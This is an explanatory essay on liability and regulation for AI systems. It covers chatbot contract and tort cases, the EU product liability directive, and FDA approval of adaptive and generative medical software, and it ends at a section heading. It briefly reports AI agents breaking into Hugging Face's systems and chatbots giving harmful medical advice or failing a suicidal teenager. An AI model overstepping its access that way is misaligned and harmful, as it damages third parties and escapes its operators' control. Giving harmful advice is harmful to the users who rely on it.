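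In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, though the decision is sometimes described as a contract case. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the ruling gives little guidance on how much care a company must take with a generative model.

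Contract law also covers bargains that one side makes by mistake. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017 a fault cut its pricing program off from outside market data, and most of the offers on the exchange disappeared. A program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, then sold ether at about ten bitcoin per coin, roughly 250 times the market price. B2C2's programmer had set ten bitcoin as a fallback price for when there were too few offers to calculate a normal one. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

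A contract can be void if one side knows that the other has made a fundamental mistake and takes advantage of it. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a program made the trades for B2C2 and nobody there knew about them at the time, so Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked to the programmer, because the program was deterministic and did only what he had written it to do. They asked whether he had known that anyone trading at such a price must be mistaken, and had meant to exploit that. They found that he had not, and B2C2 won. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who saw the trades would have thought, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

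The majority's approach would be hard to apply to an AI agent that uses a language model to negotiate. B2C2's programmer had chosen the price of ten bitcoin himself, but an agent's developer may never have thought about cryptocurrency, let alone chosen a price. Making the agent deterministic by fixing its seed wouldn't solve this, because the developer still wouldn't know what the agent would agree to. Mance's test would be easier to apply because it doesn't depend on what the developer foresaw.

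The UN Commission on International Trade Law took a similar approach in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can adopt. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the law attributes a system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose. However, the other party can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

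Unpredictability alone is therefore no excuse. In 2023 a customer talked a California car dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. Under the model law, such a customer would lose because he must have known that the dealer didn't expect the chatbot to agree to that. Moffatt would probably win, since a refund within 90 days is a plausible policy. It is harder to say what counts as expecting an action. Every company that uses a chatbot can expect it to invent some terms, but can't predict which ones. If that general expectation is enough, companies will hardly ever be able to use this rule.

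### Credit and blame

OpenAI told the Munich court that users make the outputs, while the U.S. Copyright Office says users' prompts don't control what the outputs express. If both are right, a user could be liable for a picture they can't copyright.

The best reply is that authorship requires more control than infringement, because an author has to supply original expression while a copier only has to reproduce someone else's. Someone who photocopies a novel may infringe its copyright without being the author of anything. Similarly, someone who asks "What are the lyrics of 'Atemlos'?" identifies a song without specifying any of its lines. A court could consistently hold that person responsible for the copy even if the Copyright Office refused to recognize them as its author.

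This reply doesn't help providers when the user neither chose nor supplied what caused the harm. Riehl asked for a summary and got one that described an invented crime. Someone who asks for a new lullaby and gets a copyrighted one has chosen only the kind of song. The reply also applies to providers, who can be responsible for a copy without controlling it enough to be its author. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for copying "Atemlos", although OpenAI didn't write the song.

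Providers contradict themselves if they make opposite claims about the same feature of an output. Suno's users supplied the lyrics and the model supplied the tune, so it would be consistent to blame the users for the words and Suno for the music. But if a provider argues that typing the lyrics determined the tune, it should also accept that a person who types original lyrics into Suno has composed the music.

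## Does unpredictability make an AI product defective or excuse its maker?

Unpredictability can do either. Someone hurt by an AI product can argue that a product whose behaviour nobody can predict isn't safe, and the maker can reply that it could not have foreseen what caused the injury. Who wins depends partly on whether the law examines the product or the maker's conduct, and partly on how precisely the maker had to foresee the harm.

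### Defective products and careless makers

A person injured by a product can usually sue its maker for negligence or under product liability law. To prove negligence, the claimant has to show that the maker failed to take reasonable care against harm it could have foreseen. A product liability claim instead requires showing that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Product liability is often strict, meaning that the maker has to pay for injuries caused by a defect even if it took every possible care.

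American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A lemonade bottle with a hairline crack has a manufacturing defect, because it differs from the bottle the company designed. If the design makes the glass so thin that any bottle might burst, the bottle has a design defect. A product can also be defective because it lacks a necessary warning. In many states, a claimant who alleges a design defect must point to a reasonable alternative, such as thicker glass, that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. California also lets claimants prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

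Makers have to allow for some misuse. People stand on chairs, so a chair should bear a standing adult, but its maker need not plan for someone using it to prop up a car. Liability generally depends on whether the maker could foresee the kind of harm, not its details. For example, the maker of an electric heater can be liable for a curtain fire without having been able to foresee whose curtains would burn.

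This takes away AI developers' simplest excuse, because they can expect some wrong answers, just as a bottler can expect some cracked bottles. Unpredictability is a better excuse when nobody had seen that kind of behaviour before.

It is less clear whether a wrong answer would be a manufacturing defect, like a crack in one bottle, or a design defect, like glass that is too thin in every bottle. It resembles a design defect more, because a chatbot's users normally share the same weights and sampling software, and the wrong answer comes from that common design working as usual. The claimant may therefore have to show how the developer could have built the system better. Claimants would rather argue that the answer is a manufacturing defect, which they can prove without an alternative design.

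### Unexpected behaviour under the European directive

The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products that reach the EU market or enter commercial use there after 8 December 2026. It makes clear that software is a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is still liable for the software's defects.

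Under the EU's product liability directive (European Parliament and Council, 2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses and whether it can keep learning after its release. According to the directive's recitals, which explain the rules, a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable" when that behaviour causes harm.

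This closes much of the legal side of Matthias's responsibility gap, but it would not help the executive in his example, who missed a meeting because of a lift that was still learning. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not financial loss alone.

Warnings also protect a maker less than they protected OpenAI in the *Walters* defamation case. According to the European Parliament and Council, listing every conceivable side effect doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. They also treat some misuse as foreseeable, such as misuse by children or by workers who lose concentration.

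The maker of a kettle can escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the kettle left the factory, when the maker no longer controlled it. Software makers mostly can't use this defence, because under the directive a manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates. It remains liable for later defects in software under its control, including those that exist because it didn't supply a necessary safety update. The directive doesn't require anyone to issue updates, but a maker who leaves a dangerous fault in place may have to pay for any resulting injuries. So a maker who can't predict how a system will behave may still be liable because it can correct the system.

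Control can also pass to a business that substantially modifies a chatbot without the developer's involvement. If the business then supplies the chatbot to customers, it becomes a manufacturer too. If an update or the chatbot's own continued learning changes it substantially, the law treats the chatbot as newly supplied, and the usual ten-year limit on claims starts again.

The directive doesn't settle whether a chatbot's wrong answer makes it defective, because the recitals also state that information is not a product. An Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader was hurt. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the 1985 directive, that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot developer could argue that a wrong dose is bad advice too. The better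 view is that the cases differ, because the newspaper accurately printed a columnist's mistake, while the chatbot's own software produces the mistake. The recitals describe software as capable of "causing damage through its execution", which fits a chatbot's answer fairly well, but no court has applied the new rules yet.

### Proving a defect nobody can explain

Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That could be hopeless when the product is a model with billions of weights, so the directive makes it easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A missing activity log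 can also trigger the presumption if the law requires the product to keep one.

Another presumption, particularly well suited to AI, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The European Parliament and Council add that claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works, or even why its workings make their case hard to prove. The maker can rebut all of these presumptions. A lack of understanding therefore counts mainly against the maker, who may not fully understand the system either but is better placed to investigate it.

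### Could anyone have discovered the defect?

Unpredictability can still excuse a maker through the development-risk defence. The maker must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product was released or while the maker controlled it. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer can't rely on its own engineers' ignorance of the research. A chatbot's developer normally keeps control of it after release, and so needs to keep up with new research during that time.

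The defence that nobody could have discovered a defect may depend on how broadly a court describes the defect. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine only when someone asks for the answer in verse. Perhaps nobody could have found that particular weakness. But the defence fails if the court describes the defect as the tendency of language models to state false things confidently, because researchers have known about that for years.

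*A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case under the 1985 directive, supports the broader description. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors knew that some donated blood was infected but could not tell which bags. The High Court held that the defence does not cover a known risk, even if nobody can find it in the individual product. A wrong answer from a chatbot is much like an infected bag. But the ruling doesn't bind courts in the EU, which could decide that a chatbot's weaknesses are too varied to count as one known risk.

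Under the narrower description, the defence would depend on how much testing could have revealed. If a dangerous answer appears at random once in a million conversations, a tester needs about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it, and software can run that many. A service with 100 million such conversations should expect about 100 dangerous answers, so a fault rare enough to survive ordinary testing may still hurt many people. Even a large sample of plain questions could miss a fault that appears only when questions are written in verse, unless somebody thinks of testing verse.

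Governments can keep old exceptions to the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, Hungary limits it for medicines and Germany excludes it for genetically engineered products. A government may also add exceptions for specific kinds of product if those exceptions are proportionate and serve the public interest. It could propose one for medical chatbots, for example, but would have to notify the European Commission and wait up to six months for an opinion.

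### National laws and the missing second directive

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer. At that point, Reed Smith counted twelve more countries with draft laws and found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria's government had consulted on a draft but had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company, but courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can.

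National laws may also differ where the directive was supposed to make them uniform. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts omit "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof. A claimant against an AI developer might then need to show only that proof was difficult. The directive doesn't expressly allow this omission, so courts may have to decide whether it is valid.

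The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people bring negligence claims over AI by easing access to evidence and letting courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new legislation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already provides a full set of rules.

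The product liability directive already treats an AI product much like a phone charger, and the AI Act regulates developers without giving injured people a right to compensation. The second directive would have mattered more for harms that product liability doesn't cover, such as discrimination and losses to businesses, a gap that neither argument quite identifies. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could not claim under the product liability directive because it compensates only individuals. Van Sparrentak wants new rules to cover testing and development as well, when a system may not have reached the market.

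### Chatbot injuries in American courts

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the service, and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the Constitution.

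The ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* gave claimants a way to present an injury as a design problem without challenging particular sentences the app produced. But other judges don't have to follow it, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided whether the app was defective.

OpenAI is contesting the same point in three lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, it has asked a federal court in Florida to hold that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information. OpenAI also argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

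That last argument is about a person's behaviour, not the model's. A developer may know how its chatbot will respond to questions about weapons without knowing who is asking. The claimants will need to show either that the conversations revealed the danger or that the company should have designed ChatGPT to be safer for any user who talked that way. In Europe, a maker's liability for a defective product isn't reduced because a third party also contributed to the harm, but the victim would still have to show that the product was defective.

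Medical cases depend more directly on what the chatbot produced. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California in autumn 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. In another California suit, a pastor alleges that bad advice from ChatGPT delayed his treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. OpenAI could invoke an older line of cases about books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But the court suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be a product.

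California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another person shares the blame. The law therefore rules out the argument the tribunal understood Air Canada to be making, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but not the more plausible argument based on unpredictability.

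### Ten teaspoons

The two systems are easier to compare on one set of facts. Suppose an adult with back pain asks a general-purpose chatbot how much of a liquid painkiller to take, and wants the answer as a rhyme to make it easy to remember. The right dose is ten millilitres, but the chatbot's rhyme gives ten teaspoons, about five times as much, and the user ends up in hospital. The developer had tested the chatbot on thousands of questions about medicines, but had never asked for the answers in verse.

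In the first scenario, no existing filter could reliably catch such errors. An EU user has a good claim if the court treats the answer as a malfunction and not as mere information. Asking for a rhyme is unusual but not unreasonable, and a line telling people to consult a doctor would not make the chatbot safe. The development-risk defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so the developer can't establish it by showing that no filter could have prevented the error. The developer's better argument is that people aren't entitled to expect perfect medical answers from a general chatbot. German courts may be receptive to this, because in a 2009 case about airbags the Federal Court of Justice asked whether a safer design was technically possible and reasonable when the car was sold.

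The user's position is weaker in the United States. In a state that requires a reasonable alternative design, the claim may fail unless the user can propose a design that doesn't rely on a filter. The developer could have made the chatbot refuse all questions about doses, but it would then have withheld many useful answers. In California, the user could argue that ordinary consumers don't expect a chatbot to confuse millilitres with teaspoons. The user could also show that the design caused the injury, and the developer would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Unforeseeability would be a poor defence in either state, because a wrong dose is a familiar error, even if nobody had seen the chatbot give one in rhyme.

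Now suppose there is a cheap filter that checks every dose against a medical database before the user sees it. American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution is worth taking if its burden, B, is less than the reduction in the probability of harm, ΔP, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < ΔP × L

Suppose dosing errors injure one user every two years, each injury costs $3 million, and the filter prevents 90% of these injuries. The expected saving is 0.9 × 0.5 × $3 million, or $1.35 million a year. If the filter costs $200,000 a year to run and blocks harmless answers worth $300,000 a year to users, its burden is $500,000 a year. Because the burden is less than the saving, the developer was careless to leave the filter out, and the user has an alternative design to show the court.

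The filter changes the result less in Europe than in the United States, because it mainly strengthens a European claim that was already fairly strong. Courts may consider a rival's safer product when they decide what safety people can expect, though it doesn't prove a defect by itself. The developer also can't defend itself by showing that the chatbot was as safe as any other at release, since the developer could have added the filter in an update.

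Better tools can also increase the user's share of the fault. Imagine another user who reads a warning that the filter has blocked an unsafe dose, switches the filter off and takes the dose anyway. If a California jury puts the damage at $400,000 and the user's share of the fault at 40%, the user receives $240,000. European courts may also reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was at fault. They can't reduce it for a third party's fault, so if a parent had switched off the filter and given the medicine to a child, the child could normally still recover full compensation.

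The person who only asked for a rhyme did nothing comparable. It would be unfair to blame them for not writing a better prompt, especially since people in Vafa and colleagues' experiments often failed to get what they wanted even when they tried to steer the output. A control should count against users only if they knew about it, could operate it and understood the danger of ignoring it. If many people switch the filter off by accident, that is foreseeable misuse, and the developer should redesign the switch.

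### The case for strict liability

Even with the filter, 10% of the injuries remain, at an average cost of $150,000 a year. The victims bear that cost under a negligence rule, because the developer has taken reasonable care, whereas strict liability in its fullest form would make the developer pay. Either rule gives a developer that expects to pay for its carelessness a reason to install the filter, since the filter costs $500,000 and prevents injuries that would cost $1.35 million.

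Negligence and strict liability also give the developer different incentives before the filter exists. If nobody can prevent the dosing errors, the developer may owe nothing under a negligence rule. Inventing a filter would then cost money and create a duty to use it. Under strict liability, the developer already pays for the injuries, so it would save money by preventing them. This is a strong argument for strict liability in a field where control is poor but improving. Strict liability also spares courts from deciding how well the developer could have controlled the model, which is often the hardest fact to establish.

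The main objection is that developers pay for the harm their products do but don't collect most of the benefits. Suppose the developer earns only $100,000 a year from medical questions after paying for the filter. A liability bill of $150,000 would give it a reason to stop answering them, even if the answers were worth millions to people who can't easily see a doctor. A kettle maker can add the cost of accidents to the price, but the developer of a free chatbot can't do that as easily. Insurance may not solve the problem, because insurers have little experience for estimating the risk, and one faulty update can injure many users on the same day.

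Strict product liability is also less strict in practice than its name suggests. A claimant still has to prove a defect, and courts that ask whether a reasonable alternative design existed consider much of what they would in a negligence case. The European directive is closer to true strict liability, but a developer can still dispute how much safety the public is entitled to expect.

The objection about lost benefits has less force when the victim never used the product. Bystanders got no benefit from it and had no chance to control it. A developer who doesn't have to compensate them can ignore the danger to them when deciding what to release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the U.S. Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). An agent breaking into another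 company's servers seems to be the clearest example of such an action. The rule probably wouldn't help the user who took ten teaspoons, since a user is not a third party. The victims of the Florida shooting are third parties, but a court would have to decide whether a chatbot's answers to the gunman were actions against them.

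## How do medical device regulators approve software whose outputs vary?

A regulator can assume that patients will receive the same hip implant it reviewed, but software is less stable. Its maker can retrain it, some programs keep learning from patient data, and a generative model may give different answers to the same question. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software intended to diagnose or treat disease. At first it typically authorised only AI software that stayed the same. It now accepts some changes if the maker describes them in advance, but it has not decided how to handle generative models.

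### Locked and adaptive software

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and doesn't change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes through a defined learning process, so the same scan could produce different results before and after an update.

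Locked software is easier to approve because the evidence about it stays relevant. If a locked classifier does well on 2,000 scans, that result applies to every copy sold, as long as the patients and scanners resemble those in the test. If a classifier keeps learning for six months after the test, the result describes a version no longer in use. Makers also had to apply again for any change that significantly affected a device's performance, and a program that keeps learning might make such a change every week. The FDA acknowledged that its traditional approach was not designed for such software.

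A locked algorithm can be inaccurate, but it gives the same output each time it receives the same input. A tester who finds that it misses a tumour in a particular scan therefore knows that it will miss that tumour whenever it analyses the same scan.

Under the 2019 definition, a locked algorithm gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, and it doesn't change with use. A chatbot with fixed weights doesn't change with use, but random sampling can make its answers to the same question differ, so it is neither locked nor adaptive. If its maker switched the sampling off, the chatbot would be locked, but a patient who wrote "tummy" might still get different advice from one who wrote "stomach".

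### Planning changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker get permission for future changes when it first applies to sell a device. The FDA authorised some plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), and Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August of that year. The 2024 edition sets out the three parts of a plan in detail.

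The maker first describes each change it plans to make to the software. The FDA recommends that the maker include only a limited number of specific changes that it can test, such as retraining on new images from the same kind of scanner. The maker also states how often updates will happen, whether every hospital will get the same update, and whether the software will install updates automatically. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, and suggests that makers limit how much these can change the software.

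The maker then explains where the new data will come from, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will tell users what has changed. It must set the pass marks in advance. If a version fails, the maker must record the failure and not release that version, though it may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

The last part is an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and then together, because changes that are harmless alone can be harmful in combination. For example, one update might make a program more sensitive to faint shadows, while another lets it accept images from a scanner that produces more of these shadows.

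The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and can authorise the device alone if problems with the plan remain. Afterwards the maker can release any change that fits the description and passes the tests, without a new application. It generally needs a new application in these cases:

- The plan doesn't include the change, and the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.
- The plan includes the change, but the maker didn't follow the agreed method.
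- The maker wants to alter the plan itself.

In one FDA example, a program that detects when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable can, after retraining, predict the instability. The maker can't advertise the new ability without another application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another example, a program that recommends ventilator settings improves as planned, but the maker needs a new application because it had to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one it had promised. If a maker ignores the plan, the device can become illegal to sell, and the government can seize it.

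### Retraining a classifier for moles

Suppose a company sells software that examines photographs of moles and flags possible melanomas for a doctor. Its sensitivity is the share of melanomas it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless moles it does not flag. The company keeps a fixed test set of 400 melanomas and 1,600 harmless moles. On that set, the authorised version has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

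The plan allows retraining if the company can be 95% confident that sensitivity is above 87% and specificity above 78%. Scores on a sample are partly luck, so the company has to subtract a margin from each one. If p is the score and n the number of images behind it, the lower limit is approximately

p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The company trains three new versions:

| Version | Sensitivity (lower limit) | Specificity (lower limit) | Result |
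|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92.0% (89.8%) | 81.0% (79.4%) | Release |
| B | 88.5% (85.9%) | 82.0% (80.4%) | Reject |
| C | 95.0% (93.2%) | 76.0% (74.2%) | Reject |

Version B's measured sensitivity is above 87%, but 400 melanomas are too few for the company to rule out chance. Version C finds 20 more melanomas than the authorised version and raises 64 more false alarms, which many doctors would accept. But in a clinic where one mole in a hundred is a melanoma, it would raise about 79 extra false alarms for each extra melanoma found. The company might still persuade the FDA that this is worthwhile, but it would have to apply again.

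Under a plan like this, the FDA doesn't know how the next version will classify a particular mole, but it knows roughly how often that version may be wrong. That uncertainty can matter to individual patients. Version A finds eight more melanomas overall, but it could have found 20 that the old version missed and missed 12 that the old version found. The FDA asks makers whether they will run old cases through the new version and tell patients if their results have changed in a way that matters.

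A fixed test set also becomes less reliable the more it is reused. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly 87% has about a 5% chance of passing on sensitivity by luck. If a company tried 20 such versions and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. Reusing the same images makes the results less independent, which lowers that figure, but it also gives engineers more chances to learn what helps a version pass. The FDA therefore wants makers to keep test images away from the people developing the model and, if they reuse the images, to explain how they will prevent this kind of learning.

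The company should also compare each version with the original as well as with the latest one. If it allowed each update to lose two percentage points of sensitivity against the previous version, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 80% without any of them failing. Because cameras and patients change, it will need newer images alongside the old ones, or it may end up with software that works well only on older images.

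### Can the clinician check the basis?

Some medical software doesn't need the FDA's permission, because Congress decided in 2016 that it isn't a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions such software must meet. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision, not a patient's. It must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they rely on their own judgement.

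The fourth condition makes a doctor's understanding of the software a legal test, though the doctor doesn't have to trace a calculation through billions of weights. The FDA recommends that the maker identify the information the software uses and explain in plain language how the method works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out anything missing or unusual in the patient's own data. Secrecy or complexity doesn't justify leaving this information out.

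One program in the FDA's examples ranks chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. It isn't a device because it gives doctors the full reports and shows which studies most closely match the patient. Another ranks treatments for depression in much the same way, but it is a device because it provides neither the reports nor the matches. A third, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, suggests what to do after a mammogram. It is also a device because doctors can't tell which information it used, whether the cases resemble their own patients, or what led to the suggestion. Even if the program is very accurate, its maker has to prove that to the FDA because doctors can't check it themselves.

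The January 2026 guidance changed how the FDA treats software that gives a single answer. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes the change as a more relaxed reading of the third condition. A specific diagnosis or instruction still fails that condition, but the FDA won't enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. For example, a program may recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history.

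Letting a program present a single answer is sensible when guidelines leave only one reasonable treatment. It is riskier for diagnosis, where the guidance allows this if the alternatives are "highly improbable". That assessment may come from the program itself. If it is wrong, the doctor won't see the right diagnosis, even if they would have recognised it in a list of five.

The FDA also moved its limit on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) observes that the practical approach to such software stays the same, and that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". But the limit makes more sense under the fourth condition, because a doctor who has to act at once on a sepsis alarm won't have time to read even a perfect explanation. The FDA adds that urgency makes people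 more likely to over-rely on automated suggestions.

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued these changes without asking for public comment. The FDA's commissioner presented them as a way to promote innovation in AI, but very little of the guidance is about AI.

### Why generative models strain both approaches

It is hard to write a change control plan for a generative model or to show a doctor the basis for its recommendations. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists features that concern the FDA, including open-ended inputs, different outputs from similar prompts, and changes to the underlying model.

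A mole classifier takes a photograph and returns one of two answers, so 2,000 images can test it fairly well. A medical chatbot might have to handle a rash, a drug interaction and a frightened parent in one conversation. Digital Health Insights quotes the FDA as writing that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit such devices. No test set covers everything patients might type, and the maker also has to decide what counts as a correct answer when several good ones exist.

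Varying answers are a smaller problem than they seem, at least for simple questions. Suppose two programs each get 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong. The locked one always misses the same questions, while the other has a 5% chance of error on every question. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer reduces the second program's error rate to about 0.7%, if its errors are independent, but doesn't help the locked one. Real models fall between the two, since they tend to repeat some mistakes and make others at random. The locked program's advantage is that its maker can list its errors and warn doctors about them.

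Supplier updates are a more serious problem. Many makers build their devices on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trains and sells access to. If the supplier replaces that model, the device may behave differently even though its maker has changed nothing. A change control plan depends on the maker knowing what will change and when. The maker can protect itself by paying for access to a fixed version or by testing each new version before patients use it, but only if the supplier allows it.

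Generative models also complicate independent review. A chatbot can write a fluent explanation of its recommendation, but the explanation is another output of the same model and may not describe what produced the recommendation. A link to a guideline is more useful to doctors, who can read it and check whether it fits the patient. A generative tool that provides such links could meet the fourth condition for some questions. Its maker would have more trouble describing the data behind it, because few makers know everything their supplier used to train the model.

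### What the FDA and its advisers have considered

MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met for the first time in November 2024, to discuss generative AI devices over their whole life, and again in 2025, to discuss digital mental health devices. At the first meeting, members stressed monitoring devices after release, because no test beforehand could cover everything the devices might produce. At the second, they considered hypothetical chatbots that would treat depression. They worried that a chatbot might fail to notice a suicidal user, and wanted a way to bring in a human. The committee's advice doesn't bind the FDA.

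In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not a policy or a draft policy. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) counts 26 questions in the FDA's paper.

The paper first considers grading a device's risk by how strongly it directs its user or acts by itself, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. A chatbot that explained a blood test to a doctor would rank low on both, while one that adjusted a patient's heart medicine on its own would rank high.

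The FDA is considering an approach to testing inspired by how doctors qualify. Examiners test medical students on a range of skills, not on every possible patient, and new doctors then work under supervision. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*, a device would similarly go through benchmark tests and then a check in clinical use.

The comparison with doctors helps organise the tests, but it can mislead. A person who passes an exam in kidney disease almost certainly understands much that the exam didn't cover. A model may pass the same exam and then fail when someone rewords a question. Doctors also make mistakes one patient at a time, whereas a fault in a model can affect every hospital that uses it.

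After release, the maker might periodically repeat the original benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for gradual changes in performance. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* notes that the FDA also asks whether AI agents could do some of this supervision, and whether more monitoring after release could replace some of the evidence required before it. Relying more on monitoring is reasonable for a device that suggests exercises for a stiff knee, but with a device that doses insulin, monitoring would discover some errors only after they had hurt people.

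The FDA must also decide how to handle updates to a foundation model that a device maker gets from another company. Under one proposal, the supplier would file information about its model with the FDA, and device makers could refer to that file. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) stresses that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each maker would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective. The duty would therefore fall on the device maker, which knows how patients will use the device but may have little influence over the model.

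### The first generative devices

The FDA cleared UpDoc V1.0 on 23 December 2025. According to McGuireWoods, its maker announced the clearance in June 2026 and described it as the first for software that lets patients talk to a large language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) reports that the device helps adults manage their insulin and requires a prescription.

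UpDoc's designers kept the language model from choosing the dose, the most dangerous decision. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* describes two separate parts. One talks to patients and records their blood glucose, meals and symptoms, and the other carries out dosing instructions that a physician has set. The same recorded numbers lead to the same dose even when the conversation varies.

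The separation limits the effect of a strange answer, but the dose still depends on what the first part records. If a patient reported a glucose level of 114 and the model recorded 140, the second part would apply the physician's instructions to the wrong number. Checking that one number is much easier than checking everything a chatbot might advise. The clearance therefore shows how a maker can build a predictable device around a model whose outputs vary. It is a weaker precedent for a device whose model chooses the treatment.

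Other generative products have reached stages short of marketing authorisation. In March 2026 the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to Cognita Chest X-Ray, which drafts radiology reports (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). It also chose therapy software from the company Limbic for a pilot programme (Giese, 2026, *Early Lessons on What It Takes*). Some generative features don't go through review. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added one in 2024 that gives users wellness recommendations, and told MedTech Dive that it didn't need to apply.

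### Consistent accuracy in the European Union

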